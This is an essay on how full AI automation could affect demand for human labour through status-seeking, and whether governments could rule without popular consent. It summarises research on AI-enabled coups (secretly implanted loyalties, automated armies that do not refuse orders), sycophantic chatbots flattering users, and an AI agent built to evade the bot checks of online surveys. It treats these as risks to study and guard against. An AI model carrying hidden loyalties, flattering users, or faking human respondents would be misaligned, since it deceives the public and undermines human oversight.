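Someone who cares about her status, meaning her standing relative to others, could need people as an audience, as rivals, or as part of the display. Suppose a billionaire gives a party with forty footmen. She may want their help, but she may also want other people to see that she has them. Her guests are the audience whose admiration she wants. A neighbor who gave a smaller party is a rival she has outranked. The footmen, the only ones paid for contributing to her status, are part of the display because few hosts could afford so many.

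### Why growth doesn't satisfy the wish for rank

The economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), used the phrase "conspicuous consumption" for buying things to show that one can afford them. He thought servants did some of this consuming on their master's behalf. When they wore expensive uniforms and lived in spacious quarters, visitors could see how much money their master had to spare. Veblen argued that no society could grow rich enough to satisfy the wish for status, because each person wants to have more than the others.

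The British economist Fred Hirsch developed the related idea of positional goods in the 1970s. People value these goods for how their share compares with other people's. Suppose ten apartments overlook a park and a hundred families want one. If every family's income rises tenfold, roughly the same ten families will live there and pay about ten times as much. Ordinary goods become easier to afford as an economy grows, so people have more money left to bid for positional ones.

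Status could therefore keep rich people spending after they had enough of everything else, which is one reason Imas doubts demand would collapse. But the money spent on the apartments goes to whoever owns them. For workers to benefit, human work would have to be one of the things people compete for.

### Human time as the last scarce thing

In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) imagine that everyone eventually has a machine that can make any good and most services for free. A pair of Prada sneakers that costs €870 today would then impress nobody, since anyone could have a perfect copy. Alfano and Maffettone argue that people who wanted to stand out would look for things that had taken up someone else's time, because each person would still have only 24 hours in a day.

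They would also have to offer something in return for that time, and because goods would be free, one of the few things they could offer would be their own time. A tailor might make a coat for a cellist in exchange for lessons. Since the cellist may not want a coat, Alfano and Maffettone expect people to keep using money and looking for jobs. They also expect some inequality, because a few people's time would be in much greater demand than everyone else's.

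They cite today's shops, where handmade furniture and clothes sell as luxuries even though machines make cheaper versions. They add that some shirtmakers embroider a customer's initials on a machine-made shirt so that it looks handmade. This suggests buyers admire handwork, but also that a machine can cheaply imitate the signs of it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) therefore emphasizes proof, predicting that verifiably human involvement will become a luxury status symbol and a Veblen good, which people want more of as its price rises.

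One weakness in the argument is that human time would not be the only scarce thing left. Alfano and Maffettone themselves cite Van Gogh's paintings as a good whose supply can never grow. Rich people could compete for those paintings without any of the money reaching a worker. Companies can also create scarcity by limiting production. Supreme, a clothing brand valued at $2.1 billion in 2020, sells fairly ordinary clothes in small quantities at very high prices.

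The argument also depends on who has the machines. If everyone has one, nobody needs a job to live, and people sell their time only if they want some of someone else's. If a few owners kept the machines, everyone else would offer their time to people who already controlled the food and energy. The owners might want some of it for show, but the argument does not establish how much they would want or what they would pay. Alfano and Maffettone say they have not modeled how wealth would be distributed while the machine was still spreading. They also accept that labor could become more expensive and be in lower demand during that period.

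Finally, they concede that the argument would fail if the machine could copy human beings, because human time would stop being scarce. It might also fail with a less extreme invention, such as a robot footman that impressed guests as much as a human one. Employing a human footman would then no longer distinguish a rich household from an ordinary one.

### Wanting what other people can't have

The best experimental evidence on exclusivity comes from Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. They propose that people enjoy owning something more when someone else wants it badly and can't get it. In simplified form, what a good is worth to its buyer is

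value = v + α × max(w − v, 0)

where v is what the good is worth to her in itself, w is what it is worth to whichever excluded person wants it most, and α is how much she enjoys having what that person can't. Suppose a poster is worth $4 to her and $10 to someone who can't buy it. If α is 0.5, she will pay $7. If nobody who is shut out values the poster at more than $4, the second term is zero and she will pay only $4.

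In the first experiment, 118 people in a laboratory could bid for a T-shirt designed for the study. In some sessions the experimenter rolled a die and barred the people in the matching seats. The second experiment auctioned a single T-shirt to each group. The last two took place anonymously online and offered a print of a painting by one of the researchers.

| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Less exclusion | More exclusion |
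|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt for anyone who bids enough | 118 | Median bid | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| T-shirt auction, groups of four | 274 in all groups | Seller's expected revenue | $1.70 | $4.04 |
| Print, with one or three others at risk of exclusion | 446 in all versions | Average bid | $3.67 | $4.35 |
| Print, with none or 40% excluded | 100 | Median bid | $4.00 | $6.00 |

The auction result is surprising because fewer bidders should mean less competition and lower prices. The revenue figures come from simulations based on the bids, but Imas and Madarász found that actual bids were also higher after they excluded people at random. They found no clear increase after they excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least. Similarly, in the third experiment, bids rose with the number of people at risk of exclusion if those people wanted the print at least as much as the bidder,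 but not if they wanted it less. Scarcity alone therefore can't explain the effect.

In his essay on what will stay scarce, Imas writes that willingness to pay roughly doubled when some people were excluded, and nearly doubled in the experiment that measured demand at each price. The median did roughly double in the first experiment, but the average rose by only about half. The second claim is too strong, since the median rose from $4 to $6. Not everyone valued exclusion. In the last experiment, about half of the bidders offered more when others were excluded, while about a fifth offered less. The split was similar among the bidders Imas and Madarász classified in the third experiment when the others wanted the print at least as much as the bidder did. When the others wanted it less, only about a quarter offered more as exclusion increased.

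These experiments show that some people will pay for exclusivity, but they don't show that exclusivity requires human work. Bidders bid on the same shirt or print whether or not others were excluded. In the Imas and Mandel auctions, human-made art did gain more from being the only copy. But exclusivity can also sell things that nobody values for their maker. Imas and Madarász cite a field study in which a bank opened one of its credit cards to people with lower incomes, and existing customers became more interested in a more expensive and exclusive card.

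Other people matter a great deal in this account, but mainly because they go without the good. When the roll of a die excluded some people from bidding, the T-shirt became more valuable to everyone who could still bid, and the excluded people received nothing for it. In the last experiment, a seller whose prints cost at least $2 each to supply would have made more profit by turning away 40% of the customers. The excluded people didn't have to admire the buyer or know who she was.

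### Competing through wealth itself

In the Forethought essay, Trammell accepts that rich people would at first compete for status partly by bidding up the price of things in limited supply, including human work and the beaches, artifacts and private flight paths he discusses elsewhere. But he thinks they could also compete by owning impressive investments. People already accept lower returns to own sports teams, racehorses, newspapers and famous hotels. He suspects that status was partly why Elon Musk bought Twitter and founded SpaceX, and why Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin.

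Some of these investments would still employ people. A football club needs human players if fans want to watch humans, and the owner of a famous restaurant may want a famous chef. Rockets that machines build and launch would employ almost nobody. Trammell says that in the purest case, owners would compete only to rank higher on the list of the world's richest people. Two rivals could be enough to push labor's share of income toward zero, as long as machines could build more machines without human help.

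In that contest, hiring people for show would be a mistake. Suppose one owner has $100 billion and her rival has $99 billion, and both earn 10% in a year. If she spends $1.2 billion on 20,000 attendants at $60,000 each, she ends the year with $108.8 billion. He spends nothing and ends with $108.9 billion, so she falls to second place.

Veblen wrote that competition over wealth would by itself make people "industrious and frugal," but that the rich of his own time avoided useful work because leisure was a sign of rank. Under full automation, machines could do the work, so owners competing over wealth would only need to be frugal.

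Rich people have not behaved this way so far. Magazines have ranked their fortunes for decades, yet many rich people still buy yachts and employ large household staffs. Imas and Madarász make a related point against the theory that people buy luxuries only to signal how rich they are. If that were the only reason, people could publish their incomes instead and would have less reason to buy expensive art to keep at home. These habits suggest that many owners would want more than a place on a list. Trammell answers, as he does about savers in general, that owners who prefer to compete by investing will hold a growing share of the wealth.

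### Whether a machine's admiration would count

Even the owner at the top of the list might want to impress someone. Imas notes that billionaires spend a lot of time on social media making sure other people hear and discuss their opinions. AI agents could listen and applaud at very little cost, but an owner might not care about impressing them.

In his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel describes two people who each want the other to recognize them as free and independent. They fight until one gives in, because he is afraid to die, and becomes the other's servant. The master now has the recognition he wanted, but it is worth very little to him because it comes from someone whom he doesn't regard as an equal and who can't safely refuse it. An owner who instructs a chatbot to praise him has the same problem, and he can't even suppose that the chatbot would have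 preferred to say something else.

The trade in fake followers seems to support Hegel. In 2018, The New York Times reported that a company called Devumi had sold about 200 million Twitter followers, many of them automated accounts, to customers who included actors, athletes and politicians. The newspaper itself bought 25,000 followers for $225. Most customers probably cared less about a bot's opinion of them than about human visitors seeing a large number and assuming that it meant something. Like footmen, the bots were there to impress other people, and they could do that only while people mistook them for human.

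Experiments with flattering chatbots, however, suggest that people don't discount approval just because it comes from a machine. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people imagined themselves in a dispute and received a chatbot's reply. When the reply was flattering, they rated its quality 0.63 points higher and their likelihood of returning 0.82 points higher. They also trusted the chatbot more and became much more convinced that they had been right.

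But approval isn't the same as status. A chatbot can convince someone that she won an argument with her sister without making anyone else think more highly of her. Flattery from chatbots could still reduce the demand for human onlookers if people who felt admired by a chatbot stopped seeking admiration from other people. The experiment didn't test whether this happens.

A machine's opinion might also carry more weight if its owner couldn't influence it. Chess players already use computer programs to grade their games, and a player can be proud of a high grade because she knows it wasn't raised out of politeness. Hegel's argument requires a judge one respects, but it isn't obvious that the judge must be human. If people came to trust an AI system's judgment of novels or scientific work, its praise could bring prestige. At first, this would probably be because other people paid attention to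 its verdicts, but later some owners might care about the verdict for its own sake.

People might even come to believe that AI systems had minds. Admiration from AI systems could then matter the way a stranger's does now, although it would be harder to count. A million copies of one AI system that all admire the same yacht seem more like one admirer than a million. An owner who could retrain any system that criticized him would also be back in the position of Hegel's master. For their admiration to be worth having, AI systems would need enough independence to refuse it. If the law let systems that independent own property, they might also become rivals, and one could outrank a human owner.

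In the flattery experiment, a warmer, more humanlike style did not clearly change how people rated a reply or whether they wanted to use the chatbot again, but it did increase their moral trust in it. This is weak evidence about how people would respond if they believed a chatbot had a mind, because the style may not have changed what they thought they were talking to.

### What an audience can ask for

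Even if owners insisted on human onlookers, the number they needed would depend on what the onlookers were for. A rival has to be close enough in rank to be worth beating, so hardly anyone would qualify. Attendants have to be paid, and the previous section's figures suggest that even lavish households would employ only a small part of the population. Only fame seems to require millions of people. But fans are unpaid, each can follow hundreds of celebrities at once, and no celebrity would notice the loss of a single fan.

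Fans could try to withdraw their attention together. In May 2024, campaigners urged social media users to block celebrities who had not spoken out about the war in Gaza. Some lost hundreds of thousands of followers, though for the most famous this was a tiny fraction of their total. A larger campaign might hurt someone who earns a living from advertising. It would do less harm to an owner whose income came from machines, though he might give something away to avoid being unpopular.

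Envy is even harder to withhold than attention. In Imas and Madarász's model, the owner benefits because other people want what he has, and people can't easily decide to stop wanting something. He would also have a reason to oppose making them richer. Imas and Madarász suggest that this motive helps explain why some people resist redistribution, and cite research that found the strongest opposition to a higher minimum wage among those who earned just above it.

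Senators in ancient Rome continued to keep clients, partly for display, after the clients had lost much of their political usefulness. Clients were usually poorer citizens attached to a senator. Under the Republic, they called at his house in the morning and walked with him to the Forum, and he might give them money or help them in court. A large following made him look important, and clients could also vote for him, although historians disagree about how much their votes mattered. In AD 14, under the emperor Tiberius, the choice of magistrates passed from the popular assemblies to the Senate.

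Rich Romans kept receiving morning callers long after popular elections ended, so a crowd at the door evidently still had some value. But the poets Martial and Juvenal, writing around AD 100, describe clients who crossed the city before dawn in heavy togas to collect a hundred of the smallest copper coins. If they were invited to dinner, the host might drink better wine than he gave them. Satirists exaggerate, and some clients still received valuable favors. A client could also look for another patron, but he could no longer threaten to vote for that patron's candidate.

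Other people had no choice about serving as a display of status. Veblen thought one early motive for owning people was that they were evidence of their owner's "prowess," and a Roman household with hundreds of slaves was certainly a sign of rank. In AD 61 a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the official in charge of the city of Rome. Roman custom required the execution of every slave who had been under the same roof, and the historian Tacitus says there were 400. A crowd protested and some senators objected, but the Senate upheld the custom. When the crowd threatened to stop the executions with stones and torches, the emperor Nero lined the route with soldiers.

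## Can a government last without the consent of its people?

Nero could ignore the crowd because his soldiers obeyed him, but he still needed the soldiers and the taxpayers who fed them. If machines could replace both, a ruler might no longer need most people's approval.

In practice, people consent to a government by paying taxes, serving as soldiers and police, carrying out orders as officials, and mostly not revolting. Their support can also help the government win recognition from other states. Machines might replace some kinds of support more easily than others.

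### What machines could take over

Workers' taxes look easiest to replace, because a government could tax data centers instead of payrolls. The government would then need the cooperation of far fewer people, though the data centers' owners might gain some of the leverage that workers had lost.

According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, soldiers and police restrain a government because they might stage a coup if it badly mistreats the people they come from, and because individual officers can refuse orders. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed him, found other commanders who were willing to obey, and crushed the protests in June. A government with enough autonomous weapons could withstand many more refusals, though no army can yet do without people.

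Officials can also stop a ruler by refusing to work for him. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Senior civil servants wouldn't serve him, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days. An automated central bank might have paid anyone with the right password, but if its designers had made it check who lawfully held office, it might have blocked payments to Kapp more reliably than a frightened clerk would.

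Machines can't supply the goodwill that often keeps people from revolting, but they might let a government last without it. AI could help police identify the organizers of a protest before it began. An unplanned protest would be harder to prevent, but it might be easier to disperse.

Rulers without popular support can often still get recognition from other states, which no machine can grant, because recognition has never depended much on consent. The United Nations kept seating the Khmer Rouge's delegates for years after Vietnam drove it from power in 1979, although its rule had killed perhaps a fifth of Cambodians. Consent does occasionally matter. When Yahya Jammeh lost the Gambia's presidential election in 2016 and refused to leave, neighboring states recognized the winner and sent troops, and Jammeh went into exile.

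### Governments that live on oil

Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. A government funded by oil needs little tax revenue and few workers. If governments answer to citizens because they depend on them, oil-rich countries should be less democratic.

Ross (2001) tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, allowing for differences in income, religion and past government, among other things. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where oil exports came to about 45% of GDP, would lose about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. The estimated loss was greatest in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, its expected loss would be 0.93 points at an income of $800 per person and 0.16 points at $8,000.

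Ross found no such effect for exports of food and other crops. This fits the idea that a government's dependence on its people matters, since farming employs more people than drilling does per dollar of exports. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were also more democratic. Accounting for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so taxation may explain part of that effect but probably not most of it. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces.

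But these countries may have been authoritarian before anyone found oil there. Ross's result disappeared when he compared each country only with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as geography and culture.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) on that comparison. They found that countries didn't become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources, and many of their tests suggested the opposite. In a 2007 draft with the same title, they proposed comparing Venezuela with its neighbor Colombia. Both were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917, so if their politics later developed in similar ways, oil probably made little difference.

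The draft's country studies included Norway but left out Saudi Arabia and Kuwait because those two were already major oil producers when they became independent. Leaving them out is sensible in a study of change over time, but it removes two of the governments that have depended least on taxing their citizens.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, authoritarian countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a wave of nationalizations in the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies had kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries, but afterwards governments kept most of them.

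Researchers don't fully agree that oil hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights. But *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) cites a review of 246 estimates from 29 studies that found a negative effect overall. Ross concludes that oil helps authoritarian governments survive, while its effect on existing democracies is unclear. In his data, which ran to 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

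Governments may also become more democratic when they need their people again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. That figure partly reflects wider trends, but after 15 years their democracy scores had risen about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, while protests increased and elections became more competitive. Something else that happened at the same time in many of these countries could explain the change, though Andersen and colleagues think this is unlikely.

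The history of nationalization may be the most useful part of this evidence for thinking about AI. Oil income seems to have protected rulers only once they controlled it. If most AI profits went to companies abroad, a government could lose the taxes it collects on wages and gain nothing to replace them. It would no longer depend on its workers, but it would also be poor, and might be easier to overthrow than an oil monarchy.

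### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. It adopted a constitution in 1814 and gave all adults the vote in 1913, more than half a century before it discovered its first big oilfield in 1969. The government puts its oil income into a public fund and tries to spend only the expected return each year, and Norwegians still pay high taxes.

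The last point makes Norway a weak test of whether a government can be independent of its people and still answer to them. According to Ross, oil exports made up 13% of Norway's GDP in 1995, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Kuwait. Norway needed educated workers and willing taxpayers throughout. It shows that an established democracy can survive large unearned income, but not that it could survive if it needed no one's work.

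The Gulf monarchies come closer to full automation in one respect, because foreigners do most of the work, from building towers to driving taxis. Citizens are only about a tenth of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Many Gulf citizens have comfortable government jobs and pay no income tax, but they have little say in who governs them. Kuwait has given its citizens more influence through an elected parliament, but in 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

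Rulers who can do without their citizens' taxes still care what those citizens think. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king tried to keep his people calm by announcing about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and pay. But he also relied on human soldiers, and he might have offered less if his army had been automated.

### When people refuse

The best-known evidence on mass refusal comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and the violent ones 26%.

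Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns did better than violent ones because more people could take part. Soldiers are more likely to have friends or relatives in a larger crowd, and may then refuse to shoot. Chenoweth and Stephan estimated that the largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60% chance of causing defections in the security forces. Large campaigns could also stop work, boycott businesses and withhold taxes, so some succeeded without a mutiny.

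Critics have questioned both the categories and the explanation. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that many supposedly nonviolent movements included rioting. In Egypt in 2011, for example, crowds burned dozens of police stations while others protested peacefully in Tahrir Square. Small campaigns that the police crushed immediately may be missing from the data, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it is. People may also join a protest because the government already seems weak, in which case that weakness partly explains both the size of the crowd and the government's collapse.

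Chenoweth later became known for the "3.5% rule," the observation that no campaign in the data had failed after at least 3.5% of the population took part in its largest event. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and warns against treating the figure as a guarantee.

Bahrain is the more worrying exception for anyone relying on soldiers' sympathy. Chenoweth estimates that about 6% of the population joined the protests, yet the monarchy survived. Most protesters were from the country's Shia majority, but the monarchy had largely kept Shia out of the security forces and recruited Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent forces to help. The men facing the crowd had few relatives in it, and autonomous weapons would have no family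 ties to protesters at all.

Movements have been failing more often even without such weapons. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, down from 65% in the 1990s. Average peak participation had also fallen, from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%. Chenoweth suggested that movements had come to rely too much on street protests, which are easier to organize online than a long strike. Full automation would weaken movements further, because a strike would no longer do much harm to the government or its allies.

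### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for human cooperation in seizing power as well as in keeping it. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the country running, and anyone they approach might refuse or expose the plan. If AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a small group or even one person might be able to seize power without them.

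They describe three sources of danger. AI systems in government might be loyal to a particular leader rather than to the law. Someone might secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that other people trusted. Or a few people, such as the heads of an AI company, might have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

A coup can fail if soldiers refuse to join it, but that check could disappear if armies were automated. In Spain's failed coup of February 1981, armed officers held the parliament hostage and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose the coup, and most commanders stayed loyal to the constitution. Some of them had probably been waiting to see which side would win. Machines wouldn't change sides because of a speech, so the outcome would depend on whose commands they were built to follow.

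But automation could also make a coup harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend designing AI systems to refuse to help with one, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. An army of machines that followed the law might resist a usurper better than soldiers who fear for their careers. The difficulty is preventing people with enough access from changing the rules, and making sure the machines recognize an illegal order when a president claims it is legal.

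The argument is strongest for someone who already runs a government or an AI company. An outsider would have to gain control of weapons, computers and power stations that other people guard. Rivals might also have capable AI. Nobody has taken over a country this way so far, and the argument rests on what future systems might do.

### Persuading people, or pretending to

A government that manufactures consent uses persuasion or fraud to get people's agreement, or the appearance of it, while one that replaces consent no longer needs them to agree. The two can look similar from outside because there may be no protests in either case.

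AI is already persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI outperformed champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

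A ruler couldn't count on persuading a whole country this way. Volunteers in a study agree to read or listen, but an angry citizen can close the chat. Giving to charity is also a much smaller step than accepting a government one hates. If opposition parties had equally good AI, many of the effects might cancel out. The danger is greater where the government controls the AI systems that most people use for news and advice, since citizens might not notice that anyone was trying to persuade them.

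Persuasion weakens people's leverage over a government even when they remain free to say no. Suppose 60% of voters oppose a new law. If they can hold out until the next election, ministers may have to compromise. But if ministers can reliably change the minds of a sixth of those opponents, and find this easier than compromising, opposition falls to 50% and they no longer need to compromise. Ministers who go to this trouble evidently still think that public opinion matters, however.

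It may be cheaper to fake public opinion than to change it. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. AI can now word each fake comment differently. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of the checks online surveys use to catch careless or automated respondents. A few fake answers can reverse the result of a close poll. If 505 people support a policy and 495 oppose it, adding 11 fake opponents creates a majority against it.

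Governments might also consult simulated citizens without meaning to deceive anyone. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and used the transcripts to build an AI copy of each person. The copies matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. James Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT only brief descriptions of people and found that its answers were often close to real ones on average but varied too little. A government using such a simulation could overlook a small, furious minority, the group most likely to revolt.

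Good simulations of its citizens could help a government please them, or learn how far it could push them. But predicting that people would agree doesn't mean they have agreed. A surgeon who is 95% sure that a patient would sign the consent form still has to ask, partly because the patient might change her mind. Simulated citizens also can't withhold taxes or vote a government out, so they give the people they represent no leverage.

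### Machines as ministers and voters

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be his minister for public procurement and make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had begun as an assistant on the government's website. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human still answered for it. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. Even with an AI minister, corrupt bidders could still try to influence the people who run it. In December, a court placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged bid-rigging.

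Candidates who promised to let AI decide for them have done badly. In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, saying he would follow a chatbot's decisions, and got 327 of about 11,000 votes. In Britain that year, a businessman stood for Parliament as "AI Steve" and got 179 votes. Both men had to be the legal candidates themselves. Voters may also have rejected them for reasons unrelated to AI.

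Surveys show more interest in the idea. In a 2021 poll by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm, though 69% of Britons were opposed. Some supporters were probably expressing a low opinion of politicians. Respondents were more cautious in a 2020 study by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, which asked 572 people about ways to set the European Union's budget. They considered politicians assisted by AI about as fair and effective as politicians alone, but rated AI acting alone as less legitimate.

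AI voters would raise a problem that AI ministers don't, because anyone who could afford the computers could create more voters. Newark, Delaware, used to let companies that owned property vote in local referendums, and in 2018 one man voted 31 times on behalf of 31 companies. The city later changed the rule. With AI, he could have created a million voters who would all vote as he wanted. A law could give all copies of a system a single vote, but officials would then have to decide how different two systems must be to count as separate voters.

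No country is known to let AI systems vote. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but this seems to have been publicity for an investment conference. The Idaho and Utah laws against AI personhood also deny personhood to animals and bodies of water, among other things. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent AI systems from marrying or running companies. Such laws make it harder for a government to claim that machines have consented to it, though legislatures can repeal them.

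If a government counted machines as citizens, their approval would mean little as long as the government controlled what they approved of. But if AI systems were independent and could refuse to work, their consent might matter to a ruler, and they would then have the leverage that people had lost.

### Efficiency and the right to rule

Trammell doubts that people will keep any offices to themselves for long. He told Patel that people have changed how they organize politics many times, from hunter-gatherer bands to empires. If AI-run political systems become much more efficient, he expects them to outcompete countries that insist on human legislators, judges and jurors.

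Competition could plausibly push countries to automate much of the work of government. A country whose courts took five years to settle a dispute might lose investment to one where AI judges took five minutes. But a country could automate its courts and tax offices and still hold parliamentary elections every few years at very little cost. Competition would threaten elections only if voters often made expensive choices, or if a human parliament responded too slowly in a crisis such as a war.

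A moral reply goes further than Susskind's point that some people want a human judge. In many theories of democracy, a government has the right to rule only if the people it governs have authorized it, or at least have an equal say in it. The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing the right answer doesn't give someone authority over others. A doctor may know better than her neighbor what he should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. By the same reasoning, an AI system could write better laws than any parliament and still have no right to impose them. Citizens could authorize it to do some of the work, as they already authorize central bankers, provided they could take that authority back.

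I find Estlund's argument convincing as an account of what would be wrong with a government that ignored its people. But governments with no moral right to rule have lasted for centuries, so Trammell could be right about what will happen even if Estlund is right about what should. The moral argument affects events only if people with some power believe it, including those who control the machines.

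### What could still give consent force

Under full automation, a government probably wouldn't need taxes on wages or people to do most routine administration. If autonomous weapons become good enough, it probably wouldn't need human soldiers or police either, and revolt would be much less dangerous to it. A ruler would still need the cooperation of whoever could switch off or redirect the machines, but that might be only a few hundred people.

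Constitutions could spread that power more widely. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used state troops to keep black students out of a high school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent the army to enforce a court order to admit them. The order took effect because soldiers carried it out. A country could require both a court and the legislature to approve any use of autonomous weapons against its own citizens, and build that requirement into the weapons. The court and the legislature would also need their own AI and technicians, or they would have to trust the government's account of what its machines were doing.

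Rivalry among the powerful could keep elections going even if the public couldn't threaten anyone. Suppose two factions are competing for control worth $100 billion, and fighting would destroy $20 billion of it. If they are equally strong, each can expect $40 billion from a fight, half of the $80 billion left. If each also has an even chance of winning an election, the election is worth $50 billion to each, so both prefer it to fighting. But if one faction has a 90% chance of winning a fight, it can expect $72 billion and has little reason to accept an election. In this example, elections are safe only while neither faction has more than a 62.5% chance of winning a fight.

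Factions that need votes have an incentive to offer voters something in return. In 1867, Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives roughly doubled Britain's electorate, partly to outmaneuver the Liberals, although large demonstrations had also put pressure on Parliament. Under full automation, ordinary voters could benefit from such competition even without being able to strike or revolt. But the two factions could avoid a fight by dividing the $100 billion between themselves and canceling the election. Voters are better protected where elections already exist, many groups compete, and none of them trusts the others to keep a private bargain.
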